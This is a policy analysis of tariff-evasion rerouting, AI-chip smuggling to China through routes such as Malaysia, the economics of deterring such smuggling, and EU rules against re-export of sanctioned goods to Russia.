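| Department of Commerce | $109 billion | The fall in imports from China of products that the US bought more of elsewhere |
| Altana, a supply-chain company | $303 billion | Goods that pass through a facility in an intermediary country |

If an American importer switched from Chinese valves to valves made by an unrelated Mexican manufacturer, the Commerce Department's $109 billion estimate could include the Mexican valves. Altana's $303 billion estimate may include goods that genuinely became products of the intermediary country. The White House mentions both limitations and warns that the estimates are not directly comparable, but it still presents them together as estimates of illegal flows.

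It also calls the council's $60 billion "conservative". The bottom of the council's range, $34.2 billion, comes from counting only the increase since the tariffs, which the report describes as the more central method. The top comes from a method that can count trade that existed before the tariffs. The $34.2 billion is also close to Goldman Sachs's figure, so an estimate of between $30 billion and $40 billion has better support than $60 billion. Even that would mean a lot of lost revenue, because the average tariff on Chinese goods is near 50 per cent.

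The Commerce Department also made a narrower estimate by adapting the provincial method from Vietnam. It found that $67 billion of goods went from China to the United States through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025, and put the lost tariff revenue at $28 billion. This is the report's best evidence that rerouting is a large problem. American tariffs were much higher in 2025 than in 2021, so rerouting could easily have grown. But in Vietnam much of the overlap existed before most of the 2018 tariffs took effect, so treating all of it as tariff evasion overstates the loss.

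The report does not change any tariff or rule of origin, according to Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026), but the law firm expects tougher enforcement. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US transshipment claims attempt to build ‘higher fence,’ disrupt global supply chains* (Ma and Chi, 2026) accuse Washington of blaming other economies for the weakened effect of its tariffs. Their complaint is partly fair as a criticism of the length of the list, but it does not refute the narrower estimates, which still run to tens of billions of dollars a year.

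### Servers missing from Malaysia's records

In Fisman and Wei's study, the importer gained by hiding goods and the exporter did not. Chip smuggling reverses these incentives. A company diverting restricted servers from Malaysia to China has a reason to hide them from Malaysian customs, but Epoch AI notes that selling such chips is legal within China, so the buyer has much less reason to hide them. If companies are smuggling servers by this route, China should record more of them arriving than Malaysia records leaving.

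In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight and insurance could not explain the $3.2 billion gap.

Other innocent causes might explain part of the gap between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through a dealer in Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. The exporter and importer may choose different product codes for the same machine. Goods passing through a free-trade zone may also be missing from Malaysia's ordinary export figures.

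The servers may not have contained restricted chips either. Customs codes are too broad to show whether they did, since an ordinary office server can have the same code as a machine with eight H100s. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), for example, has to use general codes for processors and data-processing machines as rough proxies for AI chips and servers.

Fisman and Wei's approach suggests a way to test these explanations. Malaysia and China also trade many unrestricted electronic goods. If dealers in Singapore and free-trade zones caused the gap, those goods should show similar gaps. If only servers show a gap, and it grew after the October 2023 controls, smuggling becomes a much more likely explanation.

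The gap also gives a rough upper limit on what this route could have carried. Two cases in Epoch AI's database imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 H100s. The same money spent on newer chips would buy more computing power, but any ordinary servers in the total would reduce the number of AI chips.

Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips on 14 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). If the rule worked, China's recorded imports should have fallen, or Malaysia's recorded exports should have risen to match them. The two-year totals cannot show whether either happened, because they combine more than 18 months before the rule with less than six months after it. Monthly figures from both countries would be a better test.

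False declarations continued after the permit rule. In October 2026, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that a shipper had declared the servers as electric components. If Malaysian officials had accepted that description and the importer had then declared servers, the shipment would have produced this kind of gap.

The other half of the route is chips arriving in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* cites Taiwanese trade data showing $2.74 billion of GPUs going to Malaysia in April 2025, 3,400 per cent more than in 2023. That month's deliveries were nearly as large as the whole two-year gap of $3.2 billion, which suggests that most of the chips did not go on to China as recorded server imports. Companies were building data centres in Malaysia, and some may have hurried their orders because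 the AI Diffusion Rule was about to limit them.

Comparing a country's imports with its exports is less useful for detecting rerouting of chips than of most goods. If Vietnam's imports and exports of the same finished furniture rise together, that suggests the furniture is passing through. But a rise in Malaysia's chip imports could also come from legitimate growth in data centres. If a data centre operator then rents the chips to a Chinese company, customs will never record an export.

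### Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power smugglers took into China by all routes through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate does not include rented computing power.

The estimate combines two methods, one of which starts with chips that left the legitimate market. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted or missing chips. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling. The median from this method is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

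A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose that half of the alleged total, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, really reached China.

| Share of smuggling detected | Calculation | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 141,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,410,000 |
| 25% | 141,000 ÷ 0.25 | 564,000 |
| 60% | 141,000 ÷ 0.60 | 235,000 |
| 80% | 141,000 ÷ 0.80 | 176,000 |

The detection rate is the weakest assumption in the estimate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the 90 per cent range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It acknowledges that it cannot confidently choose between 10 and 80 per cent on the available evidence.

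Two cases, the Supermicro servers (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed's missing chips (about 111,000), make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, so a single detection rate is especially hard to justify here. Large schemes involve more people and paperwork, so they are probably easier to detect than small ones. If so, the known cases may already include most of the volume, and the true total would be towards the low end. But one undiscovered scheme as large as Megaspeed's alleged diversion would add more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

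The other method starts with sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, using press reports in which journalists asked dealers about their stock. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

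Sales per dealer are almost as uncertain as the detection rate, since the top of the assumed range is nearly 60 times the bottom. Dealers also have reasons to exaggerate to potential customers, and two dealers may offer the same chips.

The two methods give similar medians, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Several cases appear in both, and Epoch AI notes that some chips seen on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme. Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging simulated results from each. This produced a narrower range than either method alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely unrelated. Averaging also raised the median, because an occasional very high result from one method pulls up the average even when the other result is low.

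Earlier estimates are similar in scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. But the ChinaTalk analyst started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI adapted the think tank's model of dealers, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than three separate investigations would be.

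The Malaysian trade gap is a useful check because it comes from different evidence. Its 128,000 H100s would be about a fifth of a total of 660,000, a plausible share for one major route. But they would fit a total of 300,000 nearly as well, so the gap suggests that smuggling is large-scale without narrowing the range of possible totals much.

### Fifty shipments that name the chips

Individual shipment records can provide details that national trade totals lack. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one server with eight accelerators.

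That total is less than half of one per cent of the Malaysian trade gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mentioned, so it would have missed any server an exporter described as electrical parts. The 50 shipments are therefore of little help in estimating the overall amount. But they give investigators particular transactions to follow up, and they are hard to explain as an accounting difference between two customs agencies.

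C4ADS also looked for chips at their destination in China. In government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. That is about $30,000 a chip, compared with $25,000 for an H100 in Epoch AI's cases. If the models were comparable, these buyers paid only a modest premium despite the export controls.

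## Price gaps, penalties and the incentive to reroute

Fisman and Wei found that the gap in China's import records grew with the tax rate, which fits the idea that companies cheat more when cheating saves them more. A government can make cheating less attractive by narrowing the price gap that cheats exploit, catching more of them, or punishing them more harshly. A short calculation shows how large each change must be.

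### The break-even chance of being caught

Let G be what a company gains if its rerouted goods get through, L what it loses if the authorities catch it, and p the chance that they do. Rerouting pays on average when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

The two sides are equal at the break-even chance of detection:

p* = G ÷ (G + L)

If the authorities catch a larger share of shipments than p*, the average shipment loses money. In the valve example, the importer gains $22 on each valve that gets through and loses $198 on each valve that customs catches, counting the $190 fine and $8 of wasted detour costs. The break-even share, p*, is 22 ÷ 220, or 10 per cent, so a $190 fine was just enough when customs caught one valve in ten.

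### The 40 per cent duty on transshipped goods

In July 2025 President Trump tried to raise the penalty for transshipping imports. His "reciprocal" tariffs set a different rate for each country, which gave exporters in high-rate countries a reason to ship through low-rate ones. *Further Modifying the Reciprocal Tariff Rates* (2025), an executive order published in the Federal Register, put a 40 per cent duty on goods that customs found had been transshipped to evade those tariffs. Customs could also impose its usual fines and was not to reduce them.

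The 40 per cent duty was a weaker deterrent than its rate suggests, because it replaced the tariff for the goods' true country of origin instead of being added to it. Suppose a $100 product from country A faces a 25 per cent tariff and the same product from country B faces none. An importer who passes A's product off as B's saves $25 if customs misses it. If customs catches it, the importer pays $40, only $15 more than it originally owed. Without other penalties, evasion would save money on average unless customs caught at least 62.5 per cent of such shipments (25 ÷ 40). If the duty had been added to the ordinary tariff, that threshold would have been 38 per cent.

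For goods from Laos and Myanmar, which already faced a 40 per cent reciprocal tariff, the special duty added nothing at all.

The order also left "transshipped" undefined, which worried companies with real factories in Southeast Asia because a broad definition could have covered Vietnamese furniture made from Chinese boards. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) concluded that the order had not changed the definition and that customs would apply its existing framework, which is based on whether the importer misstated the origin. Arnold & Porter sees signs in the White House's August 2026 report that the administration may change the origin rules.

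The 40 per cent duty lasted less than seven months. It rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that this law does not authorise tariffs, according to DLA Piper's *US Supreme Court holds IEEPA does not authorize tariffs* (2026). Livingston International's *The end to IEEPA tariffs* (2026) reports that customs stopped collecting the emergency duties four days later, "including all modifications and amendments".

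The Court of International Trade has since said that companies that paid the emergency tariffs are entitled to refunds, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. An importer that customs caught and made to pay the 40 per cent duty may therefore have a claim to a refund. The president's order ending the tariffs kept the other actions in his earlier orders. On paper, these appear to include an instruction to publish a list every six months of countries and facilities used to circumvent tariffs.

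### Flatter tariffs since July 2026

The administration first replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10 per cent duty on most imports. On 24 July 2026 it put duties of 10 or 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 trading partners under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, saying that these partners do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) describes both programmes but mentions no special duty for transshipped goods.

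The new tariff rates make a penalty for rerouting less necessary, because a narrower gap between rates deters rerouting without any inspectors. A seller who moves a $100 product from the 12.5 per cent group to the 10 per cent group saves $2.50 in duty, which will seldom cover the extra freight.

Chinese goods are the large exception, because older and heavier tariffs still apply to them. The White House uses tariff gaps of 25, 35 and 45 percentage points to estimate the revenue lost when goods are rerouted through other countries. It calls the gap a "profit pool" and argues that this money has paid for warehouses, relabelling and light-assembly plants. It also admits that the wider gaps of 2025 may have encouraged more transshipment, and that nobody can yet tell whether tougher enforcement has outweighed that effect. Trade experts cited by Rogelberg (2026) in Fortune blame the tariffs outright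 for encouraging the fraud.

The gaps may not stay narrow for other countries either. Small businesses have sued to overturn the July duties. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) has also proposed further action against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity.

### Fines for importers

Now that the 40 per cent duty is gone, an importer that misstates the origin of its goods has to pay the tariff it owed plus any fine customs adds. The main customs penalty law allows fines of up to twice the lost duty for negligence, four times for gross negligence, and the full domestic value of the goods for fraud. For the $100 product, the maximum fine is about $50 for negligence and $100 for fraud.

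| Fine on the $100 product | Break-even chance with the 40% duty | Break-even chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 100% |
| $50 | 28% | 33% |
| $100 | 18% | 20% |

The special duty mattered mainly when customs did not also impose a large fine. Without either, a dishonest importer who was caught would pay only the tariff it already owed, leaving it no worse off than an honest one.

Customs often settles for much less than the maximum. In June 2026 President Trump ordered it not to reduce assessed penalties by more than half in most cases, and to stop reducing them for repeat offenders, according to the White House's *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026). With that limit, an importer facing the maximum fine for fraud would pay at least $50, and the break-even chance would be no higher than 33 per cent.

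A fine deters only if customs can collect it. According to the June order, some foreign importers "refuse to pay their customs debts", knowing that foreign courts generally will not enforce American duties. The order therefore directs customs to require importers to keep enough assets in the United States, post a bond, or both. This is sensible because it secures payment of L before the goods arrive.

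The chance that customs will catch an importer is harder to estimate. The White House reports that the number of shipments with discrepancies found after release rose from 93,744 in the 526 days before the president's inauguration to 323,677 in the 526 days after it. The extra revenue assessed rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. Customs is clearly finding more, but higher tariffs also gave importers more reason to cheat. Nobody can calculate the chance of detection from these figures without knowing how many false declarations got through.

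### A server resold in China

Unlike an importer who reroutes goods to avoid a duty, a chip smuggler profits from a markup. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On the illustrative $260,000 server, that markup would be $130,000 to $260,000, before the smuggler pays for brokers and freight.

Suppose the smuggler's only risk is losing the $260,000 server to seizure on the way. The smuggler breaks even when the chance of seizure is 130 ÷ 390, or 33 per cent, at the lower resale price, and 260 ÷ 520, or 50 per cent, at the higher one. If officials can stop only one server in five, seizure alone will not deter smugglers.

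American law adds substantial further penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For one server, the second figure is greater, so the maximum civil fine is $520,000.

| What happens to a smuggler who is caught | Break-even at 1.5 times the price | Break-even at twice the price |
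|---|---|---|
| Officials seize the server before delivery | 33% | 50% |
| Officials seize the server and BIS collects $520,000 | 14% | 25% |
| BIS collects $520,000 after the sale, and the smuggler keeps the profit | 25% | 50% |

The last row is probably closest to how most cases go. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a quarter of smuggling is eventually detected, but Epoch notes that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting it. By the time prosecutors trace a smuggler's earlier deliveries in an indictment, the chips are in China and the buyer has paid. At a 25 per cent chance of detection, even collecting the maximum fine in every detected case would only just cancel the profit at the lower price, and would leave a large profit at the higher one.

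A prison term should deter a student smuggling a few chips far more than the head of a large operation. Suppose an organiser would pay $10 million to avoid the likely sentence. For one server sold at 1.5 times its price, where the penalty is seizure without a fine, this lowers the break-even chance of being caught from 33 per cent to little more than 1 per cent. For 500 servers, the gain is $65 million and the servers cost $130 million, so adding $10 million to the loss lowers the break-even chance only to 32 per cent. A large operation is, however, easier to notice and has to find many people willing to take the risk.

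### Settlements and the enforcement budget

BIS's largest recent penalties have been against established American companies. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei without licences. In 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million in total. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking machines through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. None of these cases concerned AI chips, but the last involved a third-country route similar to those in the circumvention cases.

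These sums look less severe when compared with the gain. BIS said Seagate's penalty was more than twice its estimated profit from the sales. If a seller could keep its profit and would pay about double that amount if caught, it would expect to come out ahead on average unless it thought the chance of being caught was at least 50 per cent. Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum of twice the value of its shipments, which is much harder to recover from a normal profit margin.

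Such a company may fear a denial order more than a fine, because BIS can use one to cut it off from American exports. A denial order issued in 2018 forced ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, to halt its main operations within weeks. A shell company set up in Malaysia for one deal has no such business to protect, and usually has no money to pay a fine.

BIS could adapt the customs bond for these buyers. A new dealer would deposit the price of a server before receiving it, and get the money back by later showing that a permitted user still had the server. If the dealer could not show this, BIS could keep the deposit without going to a foreign court. For honest dealers, the main burden would be interest payments on the money deposited.

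Raising the chance of detection takes staff, and BIS's whole budget for 2026 is about $235 million. The Supermicro servers that allegedly reached China in two months of 2025 would have brought intermediaries more than that, between $255 million and $510 million at markups of 50 to 100 per cent.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model has a fixed resale price, but enforcement helps to set that price. If smugglers compete with one another and seizure is their only risk, the price should settle at their break-even point, 1 ÷ (1 − p) times the cost, where p is the probability of seizure. A markup of 50 per cent would then imply that they expect to lose a third of their servers, and a doubled price would imply half. Real markups also cover brokers, storage and the threat of prison, so the true rate of seizure is probably well below those figures. But a high price in China is partly a result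 of enforcement raising smugglers' costs, and tougher enforcement will usually push it up further.

The model also treats the smuggler as one person. In practice, the salesman who earns a commission, the broker and the owner of the shell company face different risks, and prosecutors can reach some of them much more easily than others. Honest companies don't make this calculation. If they did, many more companies would be tempted to smuggle, given these numbers.

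### The case for a price instead of a ban

Economists have an argument against bans based on the size of G. A ban leaves demand for a chip in place but stops legal sellers from meeting it, so buyers bid up the price of whatever gets through and smugglers keep the difference. More enforcement raises the markup and attracts people willing to take greater risks. A government that let the chip in at a surcharge would give buyers a legal alternative and collect the difference itself.

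A plentiful legal supply shrinks the smuggler's profit because the legal price, including the surcharge, caps what a smuggler can charge. If anyone in China can buy a $100 chip legally for $125, nobody has much reason to pay a smuggler more. The smuggler's gain then can't exceed $25, and if seizure is the only risk, the chance of detection at which smuggling breaks even falls to 20 per cent. A surcharge large enough to absorb the whole markup would restore the incentive to smuggle, since a surcharge of 100 per cent would let smugglers charge up to $200.

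### The H20 ban of 2025

The brief ban on Nvidia's H20 offers a partial test of how restricting legal sales affects smuggling. Nvidia designed this weaker chip to comply with the October 2023 controls, and China bought almost $18 billion of them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the chip to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, including nearly $400 million through one dealer, Gate of the Era. The United States lifted the restriction in July, which at first seemed to reduce demand on the grey market. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

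The economists' argument predicts this pattern, but two facts weaken the evidence. The most sought-after smuggled chip was the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which had never been legal to sell to China. Blackwell chips were also becoming widely available that spring, so smuggling might have grown even without the H20 ban.

There is no good baseline either. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. Its central estimate for 2024, which allows for undetected smuggling, averages about 42,000 a quarter. The reported figure may well be only part of a larger total, but it does not by itself show an increase. Epoch AI's estimate for the ban period can't show whether there was one, because Epoch AI assumed that some dealers sold more.

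By Epoch AI's conversions, the H20s had the processing power of about 220,000 H100s, and the smuggled chips had the processing power of about 44,000.

| | Reported value | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20s, 2024 to April 2025 | $18 billion | 220,000 | about $82,000 |
| Smuggled chips, April to July 2025 | $1 billion | 44,000 | about $23,000 |

Smuggled computing power was therefore much cheaper than the legal kind, even with the markup. This comparison understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at running finished models than its processing speed suggests. Many Chinese companies also evidently preferred a dependable legal supply. Still, a developer that wanted to train a large model had a strong reason to buy smuggled Blackwells even when it could order H20s freely, so selling China a weaker chip does not usefully limit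 the price of a better one.

### The H200 surcharge and cap

The January 2026 policy on the H200 imposes a 25 per cent charge on licensed sales, which is closer to what economists recommend. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the charge as an import tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for laboratory testing on their way to China. The tariff is based on a national security law, not emergency powers, so the Supreme Court's February ruling did not affect it.

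But the policy's cap on total shipments can undo the effect of the surcharge. Suppose Nvidia has shipped 200,000 H200s in the United States, so it can send half as many, 100,000, to China. If Chinese companies want 80,000 at the legal price, none of them has reason to pay a smuggler more than that price, surcharge included, and smuggling H200s is barely worthwhile. If they want 150,000, the companies left without chips will bid for smuggled or resold ones, and the price can rise as if the chip were still banned. Smugglers will then share the profit with any licensed buyers that resell their allocations, which Chinese law allows even if the American licence does not.

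The policy does not cover Blackwell chips. If an H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100 and costs the same illustrative $25,000, the surcharge raises its price to $31,250. That is more than the roughly $23,000 that buyers paid for the same processing power in smuggled chips in 2025. Prices will have moved since, but the policy probably does much more to discourage smuggling of H200s than of the Blackwell chips Chinese developers most want. It also needs China's agreement, and the H20 case showed that Beijing may block sales that Washington allows.

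### The reply that quantity is what matters

Supporters of strict controls can accept all of this and still prefer a ban. The controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and smugglers' profits matter only if they change how many chips arrive. Suppose a ban lets through 50,000 smuggled chips a year, while a surcharge cuts smuggling to 10,000 but adds 200,000 legal sales. The surcharge would reduce smuggling by 80 per cent and raise money for the Treasury, but it would also more than quadruple China's supply.

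A high markup even serves that aim. A Chinese developer with $1 billion to spend could buy about 3,850 servers at $260,000 each, but only about 1,900 at double the price. A government that lowers an import duty loses some protection for its manufacturers, but it still collects money on the goods and has less evasion to police. Loosening controls on advanced chips, by contrast, gives up part of what the controls were meant to achieve.

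This reply is convincing as long as smuggling replaces only a modest part of the lost legal supply, which the H20 figures suggest isn't guaranteed. Legal H20 sales had been supplying very roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and reported smuggling during the ban came to 44,000 in a little over three months. If the ban had caused all of that smuggling, it would have achieved almost nothing. Many of those smuggled Blackwells would probably have been smuggled anyway, but the two figures are close enough that supporters of a ban need to care about smugglers' profits too. Those profits fund new front companies and determine how many inspectors BIS will need to keep the quantity down.

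## The European Union's rules against re-export to Russia

The closest existing parallel to the chip controls is the European Union's ban on exports to Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned its companies from selling Russia a long list of goods, from electronics and aircraft parts to ski suits. By December 2022 the bans applied, at least in part, to 2,182 international product codes (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*). European exports to some of Russia's neighbours then rose sharply, and the EU began amending its main sanctions law, *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (Council of the EU, 2014), to add measures against re-export. These measures extend a prohibition to third countries, rather than a duty as Article 13 of the EU's anti-dumping regulation does.

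### Listed companies and listed goods

The simplest measure is to name the companies involved. One annex to the regulation lists organisations that support Russia's military industry, and EU exporters face tighter restrictions on selling them dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/1214* (Council of the EU, 2023) added 87 organisations in June 2023, including some companies outside Russia involved in circumvention. The Council, where ministers from the member states decide on sanctions, added another 60 in April 2026. *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package* (Ismailov, 2026) reports that in July the Council added two companies from Kazakhstan and three from Kyrgyzstan to its sanctions and export-control lists.

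These listings work much like the American Entity List and have the same weakness: a new company can take over a listed company's business. After the EU listed the Russian crypto exchange Garantex, other companies took over its activities, and the Council of the EU concluded in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) that further listings would probably have the same result. It therefore banned dealings with every crypto exchange and service provider in Russia.

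The same regulation sets a more precise test for websites that copy banned Russian broadcasters. A site counts as a "mirror" if it meets at least two of five criteria, which include overlapping ownership, similar branding and shared technical infrastructure. BIS could adapt this test for chip buyers. A new Malaysian company with the same managers and warehouse as one that BIS had already restricted would then automatically fall under the same restriction.

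Customs officers cannot watch 2,182 product codes equally closely. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan therefore keep a shared list of "common high-priority" goods. It has 50 codes for goods found on the battlefield in Ukraine, and the Kyrgyz outlet mts.kg reports that the EU also watches 30 codes for materials that Russian arms factories need. The battlefield goods range from capacitors and ball bearings to automated machine tools, according to The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*. The list determines which exports are subject to the EU's stricter rules on contracts and risk checks, but it does not ban anything by itself.

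### A promise in the sales contract

EU sanctions bind people and companies in the EU, but generally not a Kyrgyz dealer who resells a German machine. American re-export rules apply to the dealer directly. The EU tries to reach such dealers through contracts. Under Article 12g, which has applied since March 2024, a company exporting high-priority goods must forbid its customer to re-export them to Russia. The rule also covers firearms and some aviation goods, but not sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan. The contract must provide an adequate remedy for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its government.

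Suppose a German company sells a €500,000 machine to a dealer in Kyrgyzstan under a contract with a €250,000 penalty for re-export to Russia. If the dealer sells the machine to a Russian factory, the German company can claim the penalty. But it first has to find out about the sale, and it has little reason to investigate because it has already been paid. It may then have to persuade a Kyrgyz court to enforce the penalty. The dealer could also sell the machine to a second Kyrgyz dealer, who sells it to Russia but never signed the German contract.

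The EU's April 2026 rules on selling oil tankers address the problem of the second dealer. A buyer of a European tanker must promise not to resell it to Russia and must include the same promise in any later sale. BIS already has authority over resold chips without such a clause, but the clause would still be useful. In the honest chain of server sales in Malaysia, nobody asked who owned the last buyer. If each seller had been required to pass on such a clause, every dealer would have known to ask.

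Since December 2024, a separate due diligence duty has required companies that export high-priority goods to assess the risk that the goods will reach Russia, document the assessment and have procedures to reduce the risk. They must also ensure that foreign subsidiaries under their control do the same. Officials can therefore penalise an exporter that neglects these duties without proving what happened to the goods after export. BIS's red flags, by contrast, mainly help to show what a seller knew. Requiring chip sellers to keep written risk assessments would give BIS records to inspect before any chips were diverted.

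Refusing to supply a suspicious customer can also be expensive, because the customer may sue. The April 2026 regulation protects exporters here too, by widening a ban on paying certain claims to include claims from companies in most third countries that supply Russia with prohibited goods. A server maker that cancelled a suspicious order would probably value similar protection.

### The ban on sales to Kyrgyzstan

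Article 12f goes furthest, because it lets the EU ban the sale of named goods to a whole country. The Council created this power in June 2023 as an "exceptional, last-resort" measure and set out the steps to take before using it:

1. The EU offers the country's government technical help and asks it to stop the re-exports.
2. If that fails, the EU acts against individual companies there, and then talks to the government again.
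3. If circumvention continues, the European Commission, the EU's executive, prepares a technical analysis. It should include any available trade data showing that the earlier measures have not worked.
4. The EU gives the government the preliminary findings and asks for its views.
5. The Council decides unanimously.

The Council first used the power on 23 April 2026, almost three years later, against Kyrgyzstan. It banned sales of machining centres, which cut metal into precise parts for weapons and other products, and of equipment for transmitting voice and data, including network routers, which can serve military communications and drones. Article 12f forbids selling the named goods, whether or not they were made in the EU, to "any natural or legal person" in the country, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 12f*. The ban therefore applies to honest Kyrgyz telecoms companies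 as well as to smugglers. The article also bans related financing and technical assistance.

The evidence was mostly trade data. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU were almost 800 per cent higher than before the war, and its exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200 per cent higher. The Council of the EU added that the Kyrgyz authorities had not taken sufficient measures "despite multiple requests".

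These percentages would be more persuasive with amounts in euros, since trade that starts very small can grow ninefold and still be small. They also cover all high-priority goods, although the ban covers only two product codes. Some of the goods exported to Russia may have come from China or elsewhere. Even so, the EU has given a better public justification than the United States has for requiring licences for chip exports to five countries, because Kyrgyzstan can see which figures it would have to bring down. The law firm Kinstellar notes that the EU could apply the same analysis to other countries.

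The Kyrgyz foreign ministry expressed "regret" and said it had been negotiating with the EU and had answered its requests on time, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026). Long consultation gives a government a chance to respond, but it also warns buyers. Bloomberg reported in January that the EU was considering a ban on machinery and radio equipment, which gave buyers three months to stockpile, compared with three days for the American chip rule.

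The EU can also target a single site. In the same April package, it listed the Karimun Oil Terminal in Indonesia, which it said tankers used to get around the price cap on Russian oil. BIS could likewise name a data centre that had served restricted customers without a licence. This would interfere much less with honest buyers than requiring licences for all of Indonesia, though it would help only after BIS identified the site.

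### Goods lost on the way through Russia

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov studied EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass between them with few checks. They used monthly records for thousands of product codes from January 2017 to December 2023. For each destination, they compared the change in exports of sanctioned goods with the change for other goods, and then compared that difference with the same difference for exports to the rest of the world. These comparisons separate re-export to Russia from a general boom in the three countries or a worldwide rise in demand for a product.

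Exports of the various types of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew by an extra 20 to 45 per cent relative to other goods. Exports of the two groups of goods had followed similar trends before March 2022, so the sanctions are a likely cause. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

The study also compared export records for these shipments with the three countries' import records, and about half of the abnormal exports never appeared as imports. European goods bound for Kyrgyzstan can travel overland through Russia, and many apparently stopped there. A trader can get a German machine into Russia by naming a buyer in Bishkek on the export papers and unloading the machine in Moscow.

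In these cases Kyrgyz customs officers never see the goods and cannot stop them, but the EU can ban their transit through Russia. It did so for dual-use goods in February 2023 and for many industrial goods that June. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the missing trade in dual-use goods then fell somewhat compared with other goods. This is some of the best evidence that any of the EU's measures worked, although the threat of penalties against intermediaries was also growing at the time.

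Banks also seem to have helped limit re-export. It was significantly less common for products whose buyers usually depend on trade finance, such as bank guarantees of payment, probably because banks examine the documents before committing money. Data-centre companies often borrow to buy chips, so their lenders could provide a similar check.

For every €100 fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, exports to the three neighbours rose by only about €10, including the goods lost on the way. But this average can hide higher shares for the products that matter most. An earlier version of the study, *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), found that the additional exports replaced a large share of the lost direct trade for more than 200 product codes. Russia also bought more from China and Turkey, and these purchases replaced more of the European supplies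 than re-exports did.

### The evidence since 2023

The study's data end before the contract clause and the due-diligence duty took effect, so they cannot show whether either worked. According to the Council's figures, EU exports of high-priority goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were still nearly nine times their pre-war level, even though exporters had been using the clause for more than a year. The clause may have prevented a larger increase, but it clearly had not solved the problem.

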